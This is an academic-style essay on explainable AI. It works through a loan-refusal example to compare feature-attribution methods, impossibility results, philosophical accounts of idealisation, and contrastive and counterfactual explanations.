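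Lundberg and Lee's main argument for SHAP is a uniqueness theorem. They consider explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, and show that only Shapley values meet three requirements. The total must equal the model's output for the input being explained. A missing feature must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with the others, its number must not fall. Linear LIME has the same additive form, and Lundberg and Lee show that it would produce Shapley values if its weights followed a particular formula, which its usual weights do not.

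*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, a method that works only on neural networks. DeepLIFT runs the network on the actual input and on a *reference* input, and records how much each unit's value differs between the two. It then divides the difference in output among the units that fed into it, working backwards layer by layer to the inputs. Where a unit adds up weighted inputs, each input's share is its weight times its difference. Where a unit applies a non-linear function, the Rescale rule multiplies all the shares by the same factor, the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input. The inputs' contributions add up to the difference between the two outputs.

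All three need something to compare the input with. LIME can delete a word, but as Mittelstadt and colleagues point out, nobody can delete the salary from a loan application if the model accepts only applications with salaries. The user has to substitute a different salary, and it is unclear which one. Pixels also have to be replaced with something. If the method replaces parts of an image with grey, pixels that were already grey will seem to have no effect. If it blurs them, the model will seem to use only texture, not colour. Shrikumar and colleagues call the choice of reference critical and advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. SHAP usually takes its comparison from the training data, which makes the choice less visible.

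Using the gradient avoids the need for a comparison, but it misses many effects. Suppose an approved applicant has a score of 30 and a guarantor. Slight changes to income or debt do not affect the decision, so their gradients are zero. Removing only the guarantor has no effect either, because the score is high enough. Yet the applicant would have been refused with a low score and no guarantor. Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT partly to handle cases like this, where an input has an effect that its gradient doesn't show.

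### One refusal, several sets of numbers

The loan case is small enough to work out by hand. Write 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and compare our applicant with someone who has an income of 40, debts of 5 and no guarantor. Mixing the two applicants' figures gives four combinations:

| Income | Debts | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (comparison) | 5 (comparison) | 30 | 1 |
| 30 (actual) | 5 (comparison) | 20 | 1 |
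| 40 (comparison) | 12 (actual) | 16 | 1 |
| 30 (actual) | 12 (actual) | 6 | 0 |

The Shapley calculation replaces the comparison applicant's figures with the actual ones, one at a time, in both possible orders. Changing income first leaves the decision at 1, and changing debt next drops it to 0, so income gets 0 and debt gets −1. In the reverse order, debt gets 0 and income gets −1. Averaging the two orders gives income and debt −0.5 each.

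One could instead start from the actual applicant and change one figure at a time. An income of 40 or debts of 5 would each have brought approval alone, so the actual income and the actual debts each get −1. Mittelstadt and colleagues attribute this way of counting to DeepLIFT, but that can't be quite right, because these contributions add up to −2, while DeepLIFT's have to add up to the difference in output, which is −1 here. If a single unit computes the score and applies the threshold, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule divides the −1 in proportion to the two differences in score, −10 for income and −14 for debt, which gives −0.42 and −0.58.

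LIME would fit a linear model to the same four combinations. If all four have equal weight, income and debt each get a coefficient of −0.5. As the comparison applicant's weight approaches zero, both coefficients approach −1.

We can also compare the applicant with someone whose income is 33 and whose debts are 5. An income of 33 with the applicant's debts of 12 gives a score of 9, which is still a refusal. Switching to the applicant's income therefore doesn't change the decision, whether we switch income or debts first, so the Shapley values are 0 for income and −1 for debt.

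| Way of counting | Income, against 40 and 5 | Debt, against 40 and 5 | Income, against 33 and 5 | Debt, against 33 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley averaging | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Single changes from the actual applicant | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| LIME's linear fit | −0.5 to −1 | −0.5 to −1 | 0 | −1 |
| DeepLIFT's Rescale rule | −0.42 | −0.58 | −0.18 | −0.82 |

All of these numbers are calculated correctly. Mittelstadt and colleagues say that no single weighting can be called better than the others in advance. Lundberg and Lee would answer that their three requirements single out the Shapley values, but those requirements don't determine which applicant to compare with, and in the loan case that choice determines whether income gets any weight. An applicant who saw "income: 0" would reasonably conclude that earning more wouldn't help, even though another 4 thousand would get them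 the loan.

The methods disagree only because of the threshold. The score is linear, so if we explain the score instead of the decision, every method in the table gives the same numbers as Integrated Gradients against the first comparison applicant. Neural networks are not linear, so their users can't count on this agreement.

### What an attribution cannot establish

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem in the loan case is general. Its theorems cover methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its numbers add up to the model's output minus the model's average output over the comparison cases. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's number depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

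Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone carrying out a statistical test. The user must decide, from the attribution alone, which of two things is true of the model near a given input, for example whether raising a feature would increase or decrease the output. They score the user by how often the user is right when the first answer is true and how often when the second is true, taking the worst rate in each case over all the models in question. Someone who ignores the attribution and gives the first answer with probability *p* has rates of *p* and 1 − *p*, which add up to 1. The main theorem is that no way of reading a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a total above 1.

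Suppose another lender uses the same formula as ours but requires a score of 16. With the comparison applicant who has an income of 40 and debts of 5, both lenders make the same decision on all four combinations in the first table, so the Shapley values are the same, −0.5 each. Yet a raise to 34 would get our applicant a loan from the first lender but not the second, a difference the attribution doesn't show. This is partly because completeness ties the numbers to what the model does at the comparison case, and a flexible model can behave in almost any way near the applicant and still produce the same total.

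The theorem requires that some of the comparison cases lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class of models be rich enough to include many piecewise linear functions, a condition that neural networks of reasonable size meet. It does not apply to linear models, where most attribution methods give the right answer. The plain gradient, which is not complete, can still answer questions about very small changes.

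Bilodeau and colleagues give an example of the inference they warn against. Researchers studying clinical trials took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on how well the treatment worked. The theorem shows that a value of zero does not support that conclusion by itself.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that the methods can also fail on average, both in theory for a distribution of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images. This partly answers the objection that a guarantee over all possible models is too much to ask, since a lender has one trained model and it may be well behaved. Attributions could still be informative about a particular model, but someone would have to check that they are.

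*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues assume complicated models. It proposes giving numbers to groups of features instead. In the loan case, a grouped attribution could give −1 to income and debt together. This avoids an arbitrary split, but the applicant still would not know what to change.

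Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. To learn whether a higher income would help our applicant, the lender can try incomes of 31, 32, 33 and 34 and see that 34 brings approval. They found that this direct approach can do better than many complicated attribution methods, but it requires access to the model, which applicants don't have.

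*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) extends the advice about defining the task to studies of human users. It measures how much an explanation could improve a specific decision, and how much of that improvement would come from information new to the people making the decision. It then reanalyses two earlier experiments. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, participants classified the sentiment of a text, and most of the explanations added almost nothing to what people could already work out. The framework would have predicted this failure before the study. These results are compatible with the impossibility theorems, because an attribution that can't be used to predict what would happen if an applicant earned more may still help a reader spot a fake review.

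### When methods disagree, and when they agree

Researchers often find that methods disagree on real models too. Krishna and colleagues (2022) asked data scientists what they count as disagreement between two explanations, and compared six methods on four datasets. The methods often disagreed, and practitioners tended to resolve the disagreements with rules of thumb.

Schuster and Boge propose testing whether different methods produce the same explanation in comparable contexts. They call an explanation that passes this test *robust*, on the principle that independent methods are unlikely to make the same mistake. They recognise that the methods may all agree and still be wrong, so they first require each method to give consistent results when someone varies its application in relevant ways.

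The loan case supports their caution. When the comparison applicant has an income of 33, Shapley averaging, single changes and LIME all assign income a zero, which would mislead an applicant wondering whether to earn more. Varying the comparison would reveal the problem, because the zero becomes −0.5 or −1 when the comparison applicant earns 40. Schuster and Boge acknowledge, however, that most models have no known correct explanation to check the methods against. We can still always run the model to check particular predictions that an explanation implies, so we don't have to settle for agreement between methods.

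### Whether a false model can explain

Some critics hold that surrogate models can't explain a black-box model to anyone. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wrote in 2019 that explanations of such models "must be wrong" (quoted in Páez's *Axe the X in XAI*). She argued that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original.

This argument shows only that a surrogate can't be both simpler than the model and right about every input. A surrogate can still be right about the inputs it is meant for. For example, "People with debts of 12 and no guarantor need an income of 34" is much simpler than the lender's full rule, but it is true for everyone it covers.

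Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, reconstructs the critics' case as the "rationalisation objection". On this objection, surrogates compute a different function from the original model and match its outputs imperfectly, and an explanation with both features probably provides no significant understanding. Fleisher accepts that surrogates have both features but denies that this rules out understanding, because successful scientific models have them too.

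His main example is the ideal gas law, PV = *n*RT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The model behind it treats the molecules as if they never interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions hardly affect the result. Another is a model of why vampire bats share food, in which the bats reproduce asexually and there are infinitely many of them. Philosophers of science call such deliberate falsehoods *idealisations*, and mostly agree that a model containing them can provide understanding.

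Fleisher argues that idealisations help in three ways, and that LIME's do too:

- They simplify. A person could compute LIME's linear model with pen and paper.
- They flag what doesn't matter. The gas law sets the effect of molecular interactions to zero, and LIME greys out the parts of an image that made no important difference.
- They direct attention to the pattern of interest. LIME looks at small changes to the input, which are usually the ones people can make.

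He says in a footnote that Mittelstadt and colleagues noticed the same similarity to scientific models but drew the opposite conclusion.

The two positions are largely compatible. Fleisher argues that surrogates can provide understanding in principle, and Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that they do so reliably only for people who know the surrogates' limits. Fleisher also concedes that successful uses may be rare now, because methods disagree with one another and people can manipulate them. In a 2023 talk, *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization*, he called this disagreement one of the biggest problems for these methods.

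In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez keeps the traditional requirement that an explanation be true, concludes that explanations of opaque models can't meet it, and proposes that the field aim at understanding instead. An underground map distorts distances and the positions of tunnels, but the distortion helps people understand the network, provided that the lines, stations and connections are right. Páez calls such representations "true enough", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, and stresses that what is true enough for one purpose may not be for another.

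However, most philosophers who accept falsehoods in our understanding of a whole subject are stricter about understanding why a particular thing happened. If you believe that vandals burned down your house when the cause was faulty wiring, you do not understand why it burned down. A refused applicant is also asking why a particular thing happened. Páez replies that an engineer can use Newtonian physics, which is strictly false, to understand why a bridge collapsed. That is a good reply, but it works because Newton's laws are very nearly right about bridges, whereas a surrogate that gives income zero weight is not nearly right about whether the applicant should look for a better-paid job.

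Sullivan asks how to tell a successful idealisation from a deceptive one. She contrasts the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This assumption put too much blame on farms, and the institute later removed it. The gas law also contains falsehoods, so falsehood alone can't be what was wrong with the nitrogen model.

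For an explanation of an AI model to succeed as an idealisation, Sullivan requires that:

- its purpose suits the situation, since helping someone reverse a decision may require different information from helping an engineer find a fault;
- there is a justified method for deciding what to distort, such as distorting only things that make no difference to the result;
- the explanation passes tests that put this method's standards into practice;
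- the people who receive it understand its purpose and its limits.

Sullivan considers several tests. One requires the surrogate to give the same output as the original model for every input. LIME and SHAP fail it, and in one comparison she cites, even the best method agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time. Another test, *elimination*, removes the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks that the decision stays the same. She knew of no experiment that had used this test, but thought that LIME and SHAP would not pass it reliably, since other researchers had hidden the most important feature from both.

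Elimination would be a useful test, but it also needs a comparison case. When an attribution gives our applicant's income a zero, we can't simply remove the income; we have to replace it with another value. If we use 33, the refusal stands and the explanation passes, but if we use 40, the applicant gets the loan and the explanation fails. The quality of the test depends on the range of replacements, so someone has to specify the domain.

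### When the recipient does not know the domain

Sullivan observes that the gas law succeeds mainly because the people who use it know enough physics to see where the idealisations are. Fleisher's account of flagging also depends on the user's knowledge. Setting a value to zero communicates that it is unimportant *here* only if a "competent user" recognises the zero as an obvious falsehood. A physicist knows that molecules interact, but a loan applicant who reads "income: 0" has no reason to doubt that it is a fact about the lender's model.

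The applicant would also fail Fleisher's standard for understanding, which requires the ability to use the causal information in an explanation. Someone who gives up looking for a better job because of that zero has used the information wrongly. Fleisher's reply therefore answers the claim that surrogates can never explain, but not Mittelstadt and colleagues' complaint about lay recipients.

Páez's reply fares better because it includes their condition. He says his view of the value of scientific models is "exactly the opposite" of theirs, but he quotes their warning with approval and requires surrogates to be "absolutely transparent about their limitations". Sullivan's conditions fare better for the same reason. Neither defends giving an applicant a bare list of weights.

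There is some evidence that people will not discover a simplified model's limits for themselves. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that people tend to trust explanations too much and to rely too heavily on systems that seem transparent. Their user study shows that explanations can deceive even when they follow the field's best practice. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, adds that technical limits, human biases and an organisation's priorities can combine to produce explanations that hide critical limitations, without anyone intending to deceive.

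Stating the limits clearly is hard. The lender could add that it compared our applicant with someone who had an income of 33 and debts of 5. That would be honest, but few applicants would work out from it that an income of 34 might bring approval. They need to know which conclusions the numbers support. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested a measure of how well the surrogate fits, but that would not tell them either. More detail may also make an explanation harder to use. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for identifying fake reviews, warns of explanations that are faithful to the model but unusable, and of the opposite failure, friendly explanations that are only loosely connected to what the model did.

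Rudin avoids the problem by recommending that organisations use models people can interpret from the start for high-stakes decisions. She argues that these are often as accurate as black boxes. If the lender publishes its actual rule, the applicant doesn't need a surrogate or have to know its domain. Fleisher agrees that interpretable models are preferable where accuracy is comparable, but notes that many developers see an advantage for neural networks in tasks such as translation and image recognition. The recommendation is therefore much more practical for a loan model with three named inputs than for a chatbot.

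A lender that uses a black box can still state the conditions under which its explanation holds: "With debts of 12 thousand and no guarantor, you would need an income of 34 thousand." An applicant can read this correctly without knowing about surrogates, and the lender can check it by running the model. With hundreds of inputs, though, the list of those that must stay the same would be far too long for a letter, so someone would have to decide which ones the applicant is likely to change and list only those.

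## Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* states how the input would have had to differ for the output to differ. For example, a lender might write, "With debts of 12 thousand and no guarantor, you would need an income of 34 thousand." Mittelstadt and colleagues preferred counterfactual explanations to surrogate models partly because they thought, relying on Tim Miller's review of research on explanation, that counterfactuals were closer to the way people explain things to one another.

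### How people explain things to one another

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller thought that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. He concluded from the survey that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

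Explanations are contrastive in van Fraassen's sense, since the questioner usually has an alternative in mind. Miller calls what happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. People often leave the foil unsaid, so "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean "rather than leave it closed" or "rather than turn on the air conditioning". "Because she was hot" answers the first question but not the second, since being hot is a reason to do either.

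The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber don't accept that every why-question has a foil. They think that people sometimes just want to know how a fact came about, usually out of curiosity, and that they ask contrastive questions when something surprises them. The experiments in Miller's review support the more modest claim that people use contrasts when they explain. In one, Chin-Parker and Cantelon asked some participants to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a certain category. The first group mentioned more features, while the second focused on those that distinguished the category from others. Lim and Dey found that people also ask "Why not?" questions about software.

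People explain an event by citing one or two of its many causes. The philosopher David Lewis lists an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car as joint causes of a crash. Much of the evidence about which causes people pick comes from experiments with short stories. Kahneman and Tversky told participants about a Mr Jones, who died when a truck hit his car, and asked them to complete a sentence beginning "if only". Participants tended to change his route home if the story said it was unusual, and the time he left if it said he had left early. Girotto and colleagues used a story about a Mr Bianchi, who came home too late to save his wife after stopping at a bar and being delayed by three things beyond his control. Participants overwhelmingly changed the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence. People seem to look for causes that were abnormal or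 that someone could have controlled.

People who ask for an explanation are less interested in statistics than in causes. Miller's example is a student who asks why they got 50% in an exam and is told that most students got about 50%. The answer may be true, but the student still doesn't know what went wrong.

Explanations are social because they are part of a conversation, and a good explainer considers what the listener already knows. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a report about George, whom the police had charged with assault after a school fight. Some then explained the assault to a person who knew about George, and others to a person who knew about the circumstances of the fight. Both groups tended to mention what their listener didn't know.

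Including too much can also make an explanation worse. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from the hours he studied each week. Adding irrelevant facts about him made the predictions less extreme. The effect disappeared in a later experiment when participants learned that the facts had been chosen at random, so people had probably been assuming that anything they were told must matter. A refusal letter that lists every input might similarly make the decisive ones seem less important.

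### Why refused rather than approved?

In *Making a Difference*, Peter Lipton observes that the oxygen and the spark both caused a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. His 1990 *difference condition* is a rule for choosing among causes when the question is contrastive. To explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event from the history of not-Q. A corresponding event is roughly one that would have done for Q what the cause did for P.

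Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods. If someone asks why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to say that the creature has six legs, since a spider has eight. Explaining the label without a contrast would also require citing the eyes, the wings and the lack of a sting.

In the loan case, P is the refusal and Q is approval. The applicant's debts of 12 are a cause of the refusal, and debts of 10 or less would have led to approval. The income and the missing guarantor meet the condition in the same way. The condition rules out none of these causes because the lender can only approve or refuse, so "rather than approved" adds nothing to "refused". Lipton recognised the general problem that asking why P happened rather than not-P amounts to asking for all the causes of P.

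The condition is more useful when there are other possible outcomes. Suppose the lender sends applications that fail its rule to a loan officer if the applicant has been a customer for at least five years. Our applicant has been a customer for three years, and asks why they were refused rather than sent for review. The five-year requirement is the whole answer to that question, and the income, debts and guarantor are irrelevant.

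Some philosophers doubt that contrast adds anything to older theories. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite David-Hillel Ruben, who questions whether causal explanations are always contrastive and thinks traditional theories can handle those that are. Temple argued in 1988 that "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?", which is an ordinary question about a conjunction. Lipton replied that the two questions need different answers. Someone who knows only that a creature has four wings can say why the program labelled it "bee" rather than "fly", because flies have two, but can't give all the causes of its being labelled "bee" and not "fly".

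Lipton is right that contrast narrows the answer, but older theories may still be able to provide it. Miller (2021) proves a theorem in *Contrastive explanation* that gives Ruben some support. If exactly one of P and Q had to happen, the ordinary causes of P are the same facts that explain why P happened rather than Q. An interventionist like Woodward could therefore answer contrastive questions without a new theory, but would still have to find out what Q is, which only the questioner knows.

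### Miller's definition in steps

Miller's 2021 paper turns Lipton's condition into a formal definition. It uses Halpern and Pearl's *structural causal models*, which consist of variables and functions that determine the values of some variables from others. In the loan case, the variables are income, debts, guarantor and decision, and the lender's rule is the function that determines the decision.

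In such a model, a fact or set of facts is an *actual cause* of an outcome if three conditions hold. The facts and the outcome are both real, changing the facts while holding other variables at their actual values would have prevented the outcome, and no smaller subset of those facts meets the first two conditions. The income of 30 is an actual cause of the refusal because an income of 34, with everything else unchanged, would have prevented it.

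A *contrastive cause* is a pair of settings for the same variable or variables, one actual and one hypothetical. For a fact P and a foil Q, Miller requires that:

1. the actual setting is at least part of an actual cause of P;
2. Q did not happen;
3. in some hypothetical situation that the model allows, the other setting is at least part of a cause of Q;
4. the two settings have no values in common;
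5. the pair includes as many variables as the other conditions permit.

For "bee rather than fly", this gives two pairs, a sting against no sting and four wings against two. The explanation omits the six legs because flies also have six. If someone asks why the program didn't say "octopus", the third condition fails, and the right response is that the program has no such label. The loan case gives three kinds of pair, such as debts of 12 against 10, an income of 30 against 34, and no guarantor against a guarantor.

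Whether a contrastive cause counts as an explanation depends on what the questioner knows. They must accept that P happened and Q didn't, and they must have been unsure about the pair of facts that makes up the cause. Suppose an applicant knows the lender's rule and has a guarantor, but a clerk forgot to enter the guarantor's name. "There is no guarantor on file" is then an explanation. Most applicants know their own figures but not the rule, so for them Miller allows the explanation to include a statement about the model, such as "we refuse anyone with a score below 10 and no guarantor".

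Miller also covers questions about two things that both happened, which he calls *bi-factual*. For example, an applicant may ask why the lender refused them this year after approving them last year with the same figures. If the threshold was 5 last year, their score of 6 was high enough then, and the explanation is that the model changed. Miller knew of no work in explainable AI that answered questions like this, although he cites a study in which some intensive-care clinicians wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis.

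The definition does not specify how large the hypothetical change should be. An income of 50 would also have led to approval, so the pair of 30 and 50 meets all five conditions, just as 30 and 34 does. The definition also leaves open whether the lender should mention income or debts.

### Comparing outcomes and varying inputs

A contrastive explanation compares outcomes, while a counterfactual explanation varies inputs, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. "Your neighbour got a loan and you didn't because your neighbour has a guarantor" is contrastive, and it compares two real applications without changing either. "With an income of 50 and no debts, you would have been approved" is a true counterfactual, but it combines two changes when either would have been enough, so it doesn't isolate what made the difference. Miller complains that most methods for answering "Why not?"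 questions are counterfactual in this sense, and that others explain the fact and the foil separately. With both kinds of method, the user has to work out the difference.

Researchers still mix up the terms "contrastive" and "counterfactual". In *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) call their answer to a "why not" question counterfactual, but it is a minimal set of conditions that separates one output from another, which is closer to what Miller calls contrastive.

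Their method works on networks whose units replace negative sums with zero. Such a network computes a linear function as long as the same units stay at zero. Its inputs therefore fall into regions with flat boundaries, and a set of linear inequalities determines the output within each region. To answer "why", the method finds the region that contains the input, adds the inequalities under which the network gives its actual output, and deletes any that the others already imply. To answer "why not", it searches outwards through neighbouring regions until it finds one where the network gives the other output. These answers are exact, unlike those from a surrogate model. But a network with *n* units could have up to 2ⁿ regions, so Woods and colleagues examine only those near the input. For a large network, the list of inequalities could also be too long to read.

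### Finding the nearest counterfactual

The standard way to find a single counterfactual comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). Some philosophers hold that you know something only if you would not have believed it had it been false. Wachter and colleagues adapted this into a test for explanations, in which q explains someone's belief in p if they would not believe p without q, whether or not q has anything to do with p in the world. They treat a model's output like such a belief, so they can explain it without knowing what causes what outside the model.

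Their method looks for the input that is closest to the real one and gets the desired output:

argmin over *c*, max over *λ*, of *λ*(*f*(*c*) − *T*)² + *d*(*c*, *x*)

Here *x* is the actual input, *c* is a candidate for the altered input, *f*(*c*) is the model's output for that candidate, *T* is the target output, and *d* measures the distance between *c* and *x*. The number *λ* sets the penalty for missing the target. If *f*(*c*) differs from *T*, a large enough *λ* makes the total as large as we like, so the minimisation selects the candidate nearest to *x* among those that hit the target. In practice, a program finds the best *c* for a moderate *λ*, then raises *λ* and repeats the search until the output is close enough to the target.

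In the loan case, *f* is the score and *T* is the threshold of 10, leaving the guarantor aside for now. Distance is the sum of the changes in income and debts, in thousands. When *λ* is 1, the best candidate keeps the income at 30 and lowers the debts to 10.125, which gives a score of 9.75, just below the threshold. When *λ* is 10, the debts fall to 10.0125 and the score is 9.975. As *λ* keeps growing, the debts approach 10.

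The result depends on how we measure distance. Suppose that incomes typically vary by 10 thousand among applicants and debts by 2 thousand, and divide each change by the typical variation:

| Change that raises the score to 10 | Distance in thousands | Distance in typical spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Income from 30 to 34 | 4 | 4/10 = 0.4 |
| Debts from 12 to 10 | 2 | 2/2 = 1 |
| Income to 32 and debts to 11 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2/10 + 1/2 = 0.7 |

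When changes are measured in thousands, the nearest counterfactual is to owe less, but when they are measured in typical spreads, it is to earn more. The applicant, the rule and the decision are the same in both cases, so the distance measure determines which explanation the applicant gets. Leaving the figures in their original units doesn't avoid the choice. If the lender recorded debts in hundreds and income in thousands, the change in debts would count as 20, and earning more would be the nearest counterfactual. As *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out, the scales of different features rarely correspond in any meaningful way.

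Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's *median absolute deviation* and adding up the results. This deviation is the median of people's distances from the feature's median, and it is less sensitive to extreme cases than the standard deviation. Adding the changes rather than their squares also tends to produce explanations that alter only a few features. If we instead measured the changes in thousands and added their squares, the nearest counterfactual for our applicant would be an income of 30.8 and debts of 10.4. These figures are correct but would be awkward to give in a letter.

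However, their formula fails for the guarantor if fewer than half of the applicants have one, because it divides by the median absolute deviation, which is then zero. Somebody at the lender would have to decide how far "no guarantor" is from "guarantor".

Wachter and colleagues use a small network to show how much the choice of distance measure matters. The network predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what would have given each student an average prediction. With unscaled squared distances, one student would have needed an earlier grade average of −1.6 instead of 3.7, and another would have needed 8.4 instead of 2.7. The search changed the grades because they have a much narrower range than the exam scores, so even an absurd change counted as a small distance. With the recommended measure, the grades stayed the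 same. The first student, whose original prediction was above average, would have needed an exam score of 32.4 instead of 48, and the second would have needed 34.9 instead of 18.3.

The problem is worse for images, where the same kind of search can find changes to a photograph that a person can barely see but that make a network label it as something else. Wachter and colleagues think this happens because the altered image is slightly unlike any real photograph. They conclude that whether a counterfactual is possible matters at least as much as how near it is, and that more research is needed before anyone can rely on counterfactuals to explain image labels.

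### Too many correct answers

Infinitely many combinations of income and debts score at least 10, and each gives a correct counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues accept this and suggest offering several different ones, which a program can find by starting its search from different random points. Our applicant could learn that an income of 34, debts of 10 or a guarantor would each have been enough. That is nearly as informative as the rule when there are only three inputs, but with three hundred the lender would have to choose which ones to mention.

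Mittelstadt and colleagues see two dangers in that choice. The counterfactual may be irrelevant to what the person wants to know, and whoever selects it can steer the person away from questioning the decision. For example, a lender could tell everyone it refuses that a guarantor would have changed the result. This would be true, and it would bring in people who promise to cover the lender's losses, but no applicant would learn that debts count double.

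### Changes that nobody can make

Wachter and colleagues' method produced a counterfactual for one of the law students in which the prediction would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and were white. This is useless as advice, and we could prevent it by not letting the search change race. But then the student would not find out that their race had lowered the network's prediction, which is much more important than the exam score if they want to contest it.

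Wachter and colleagues say that an explanation may help someone understand a decision, contest it or get a different result next time. The example shows that one counterfactual may not do all three. None of the counterfactuals for white students changed their race, but that is not evidence that race made no difference to the predictions about them, because a nearest counterfactual shows only some of what the output depended on.

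Other changes are possible in principle but not for a particular person. Someone on a fixed pay scale can't earn another 4 thousand just because that is a small difference between applicants. The spreads in the table describe how much people differ from one another, which is a poor guide to how much one of them can change. If people look first for causes that someone could have controlled, as Girotto's participants did, applicants will probably take the nearest counterfactual as advice, whether or not the method was designed with that in mind.

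### Counterfactuals as advice

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual as a description of what would happen if some variables changed and all others stayed the same. A counterfactual used as advice therefore ignores the side effects of a change, such as the extra expenses that can come with a higher income.

Wachter and colleagues leave out such connections because, they argue, accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public, and many uses don't need them. If the applicant is checking whether the lender recorded their income correctly, it makes sense to change the income alone, since a typing error in one box doesn't affect the others. This argument supports using counterfactuals to find mistakes, but not to give advice.

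A better distance measure also wouldn't prevent advice that brings approval without making default less likely, such as having a relative pay off some of the debt. To prevent such advice, the lender would need to know which changes affect repayment, the kind of causal knowledge that Wachter and colleagues wanted to do without. More recently, *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* proposed designing the model and the advice together, accepting that this requires causal knowledge.

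### Whether counterfactuals help people understand

Miller's review shows that people ask contrastive questions and use contrasts in their answers. It doesn't follow that counterfactuals help people understand a model better than other kinds of explanation do. Woods and colleagues wrote in 2026 that researchers don't yet fully understand what makes an explanation good and need to test explanations on real users.

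An experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, which Miller describes, gives some reason for doubt. They gave users explanations of a program's song recommendations that varied in soundness (whether what the explanation said was correct) and completeness (whether it covered all the underlying causes), then assessed how well the users understood the program. Explanations that were both sound and complete worked best, though they took more effort. Completeness improved understanding more than soundness did. Users liked sound but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification when they got them.

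A single counterfactual is a sound but very incomplete explanation, although the experiment did not test counterfactuals. An applicant told only that an income of 34 would have been enough cannot work out that, with debts of 14, they would need 38.

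## Explanation and justification of a decision

A loan applicant who was refused and learns that an income of 34 thousand would have been enough knows something about how the lender decided, but may still want to know whether the decision was right. Biran and McKeown, whom Mittelstadt and colleagues cite, use *explanation* for an answer to "how did the system arrive at the prediction?" and *justification* for an answer to "why should we believe the prediction is correct?"

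Someone who asks "Why did you refuse me?" may want an explanation of the decision or a justification for it. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) observe that people who want a decision explained generally want "the reasons or justifications" for it. But they define an explanation as a description, in terms a person can follow, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion, which is closer to Biran and McKeown's "how" question.

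### Having one without the other

If a clerk forgot to enter the applicant's guarantor, the score of 6 and the blank in the guarantor box completely explain the refusal, but the refusal was a mistake. The rule may also be at fault. Suppose the lender used a threshold of 5 last year, and borrowers who scored between 5 and 10 repaid as reliably as those just above 10. The score of 6 still explains this year's refusal, but it is no reason to think the applicant would have defaulted.

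A decision can also be justified when nobody can explain it. Suppose another lender has a neural network that no one can interpret. In a trial, the lender gives loans to 1,000 people the network would have refused and 1,000 it would have approved. In the first group, 400 people default, compared with 30 in the second. These figures are a good reason to follow the network's recommendation about the next applicant, even though no one can say which facts about that applicant produced it.

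Facts that played no part in a decision can still justify it. Suppose our lender discovers after the refusal that the applicant has missed payments on another loan. The missed payments support the refusal, but a letter that gave them as the reason would be false, because the model never had that information.

Biran and McKeown ask only whether a prediction is correct, but a correct prediction is not always enough to justify acting on it. The pneumonia model was correct that patients with asthma had died less often, but acting on that pattern would have put them in danger. A lender's predictions could likewise be accurate partly because they draw on something lenders should not use, such as ethnicity. Mittelstadt and colleagues, citing Binns, note that people can legitimately disagree about which standards of evidence and ethics an automated decision should meet, and that it may take a democratic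 process to settle this.

Biran and McKeown also think that a satisfactory explanation will justify the decision to anyone with enough expertise, which seems too optimistic. A credit analyst who reads the lender's rule can see that counting debts against people makes sense. But the analyst would need repayment records to know whether debts should count double, and could not learn about the missing guarantor from the rule. Expertise does help people judge a system from an explanation, but their judgement may be unfavourable. A doctor who learned that asthma lowered the predicted risk would probably trust the pneumonia model less.

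### Explanations that people can argue with

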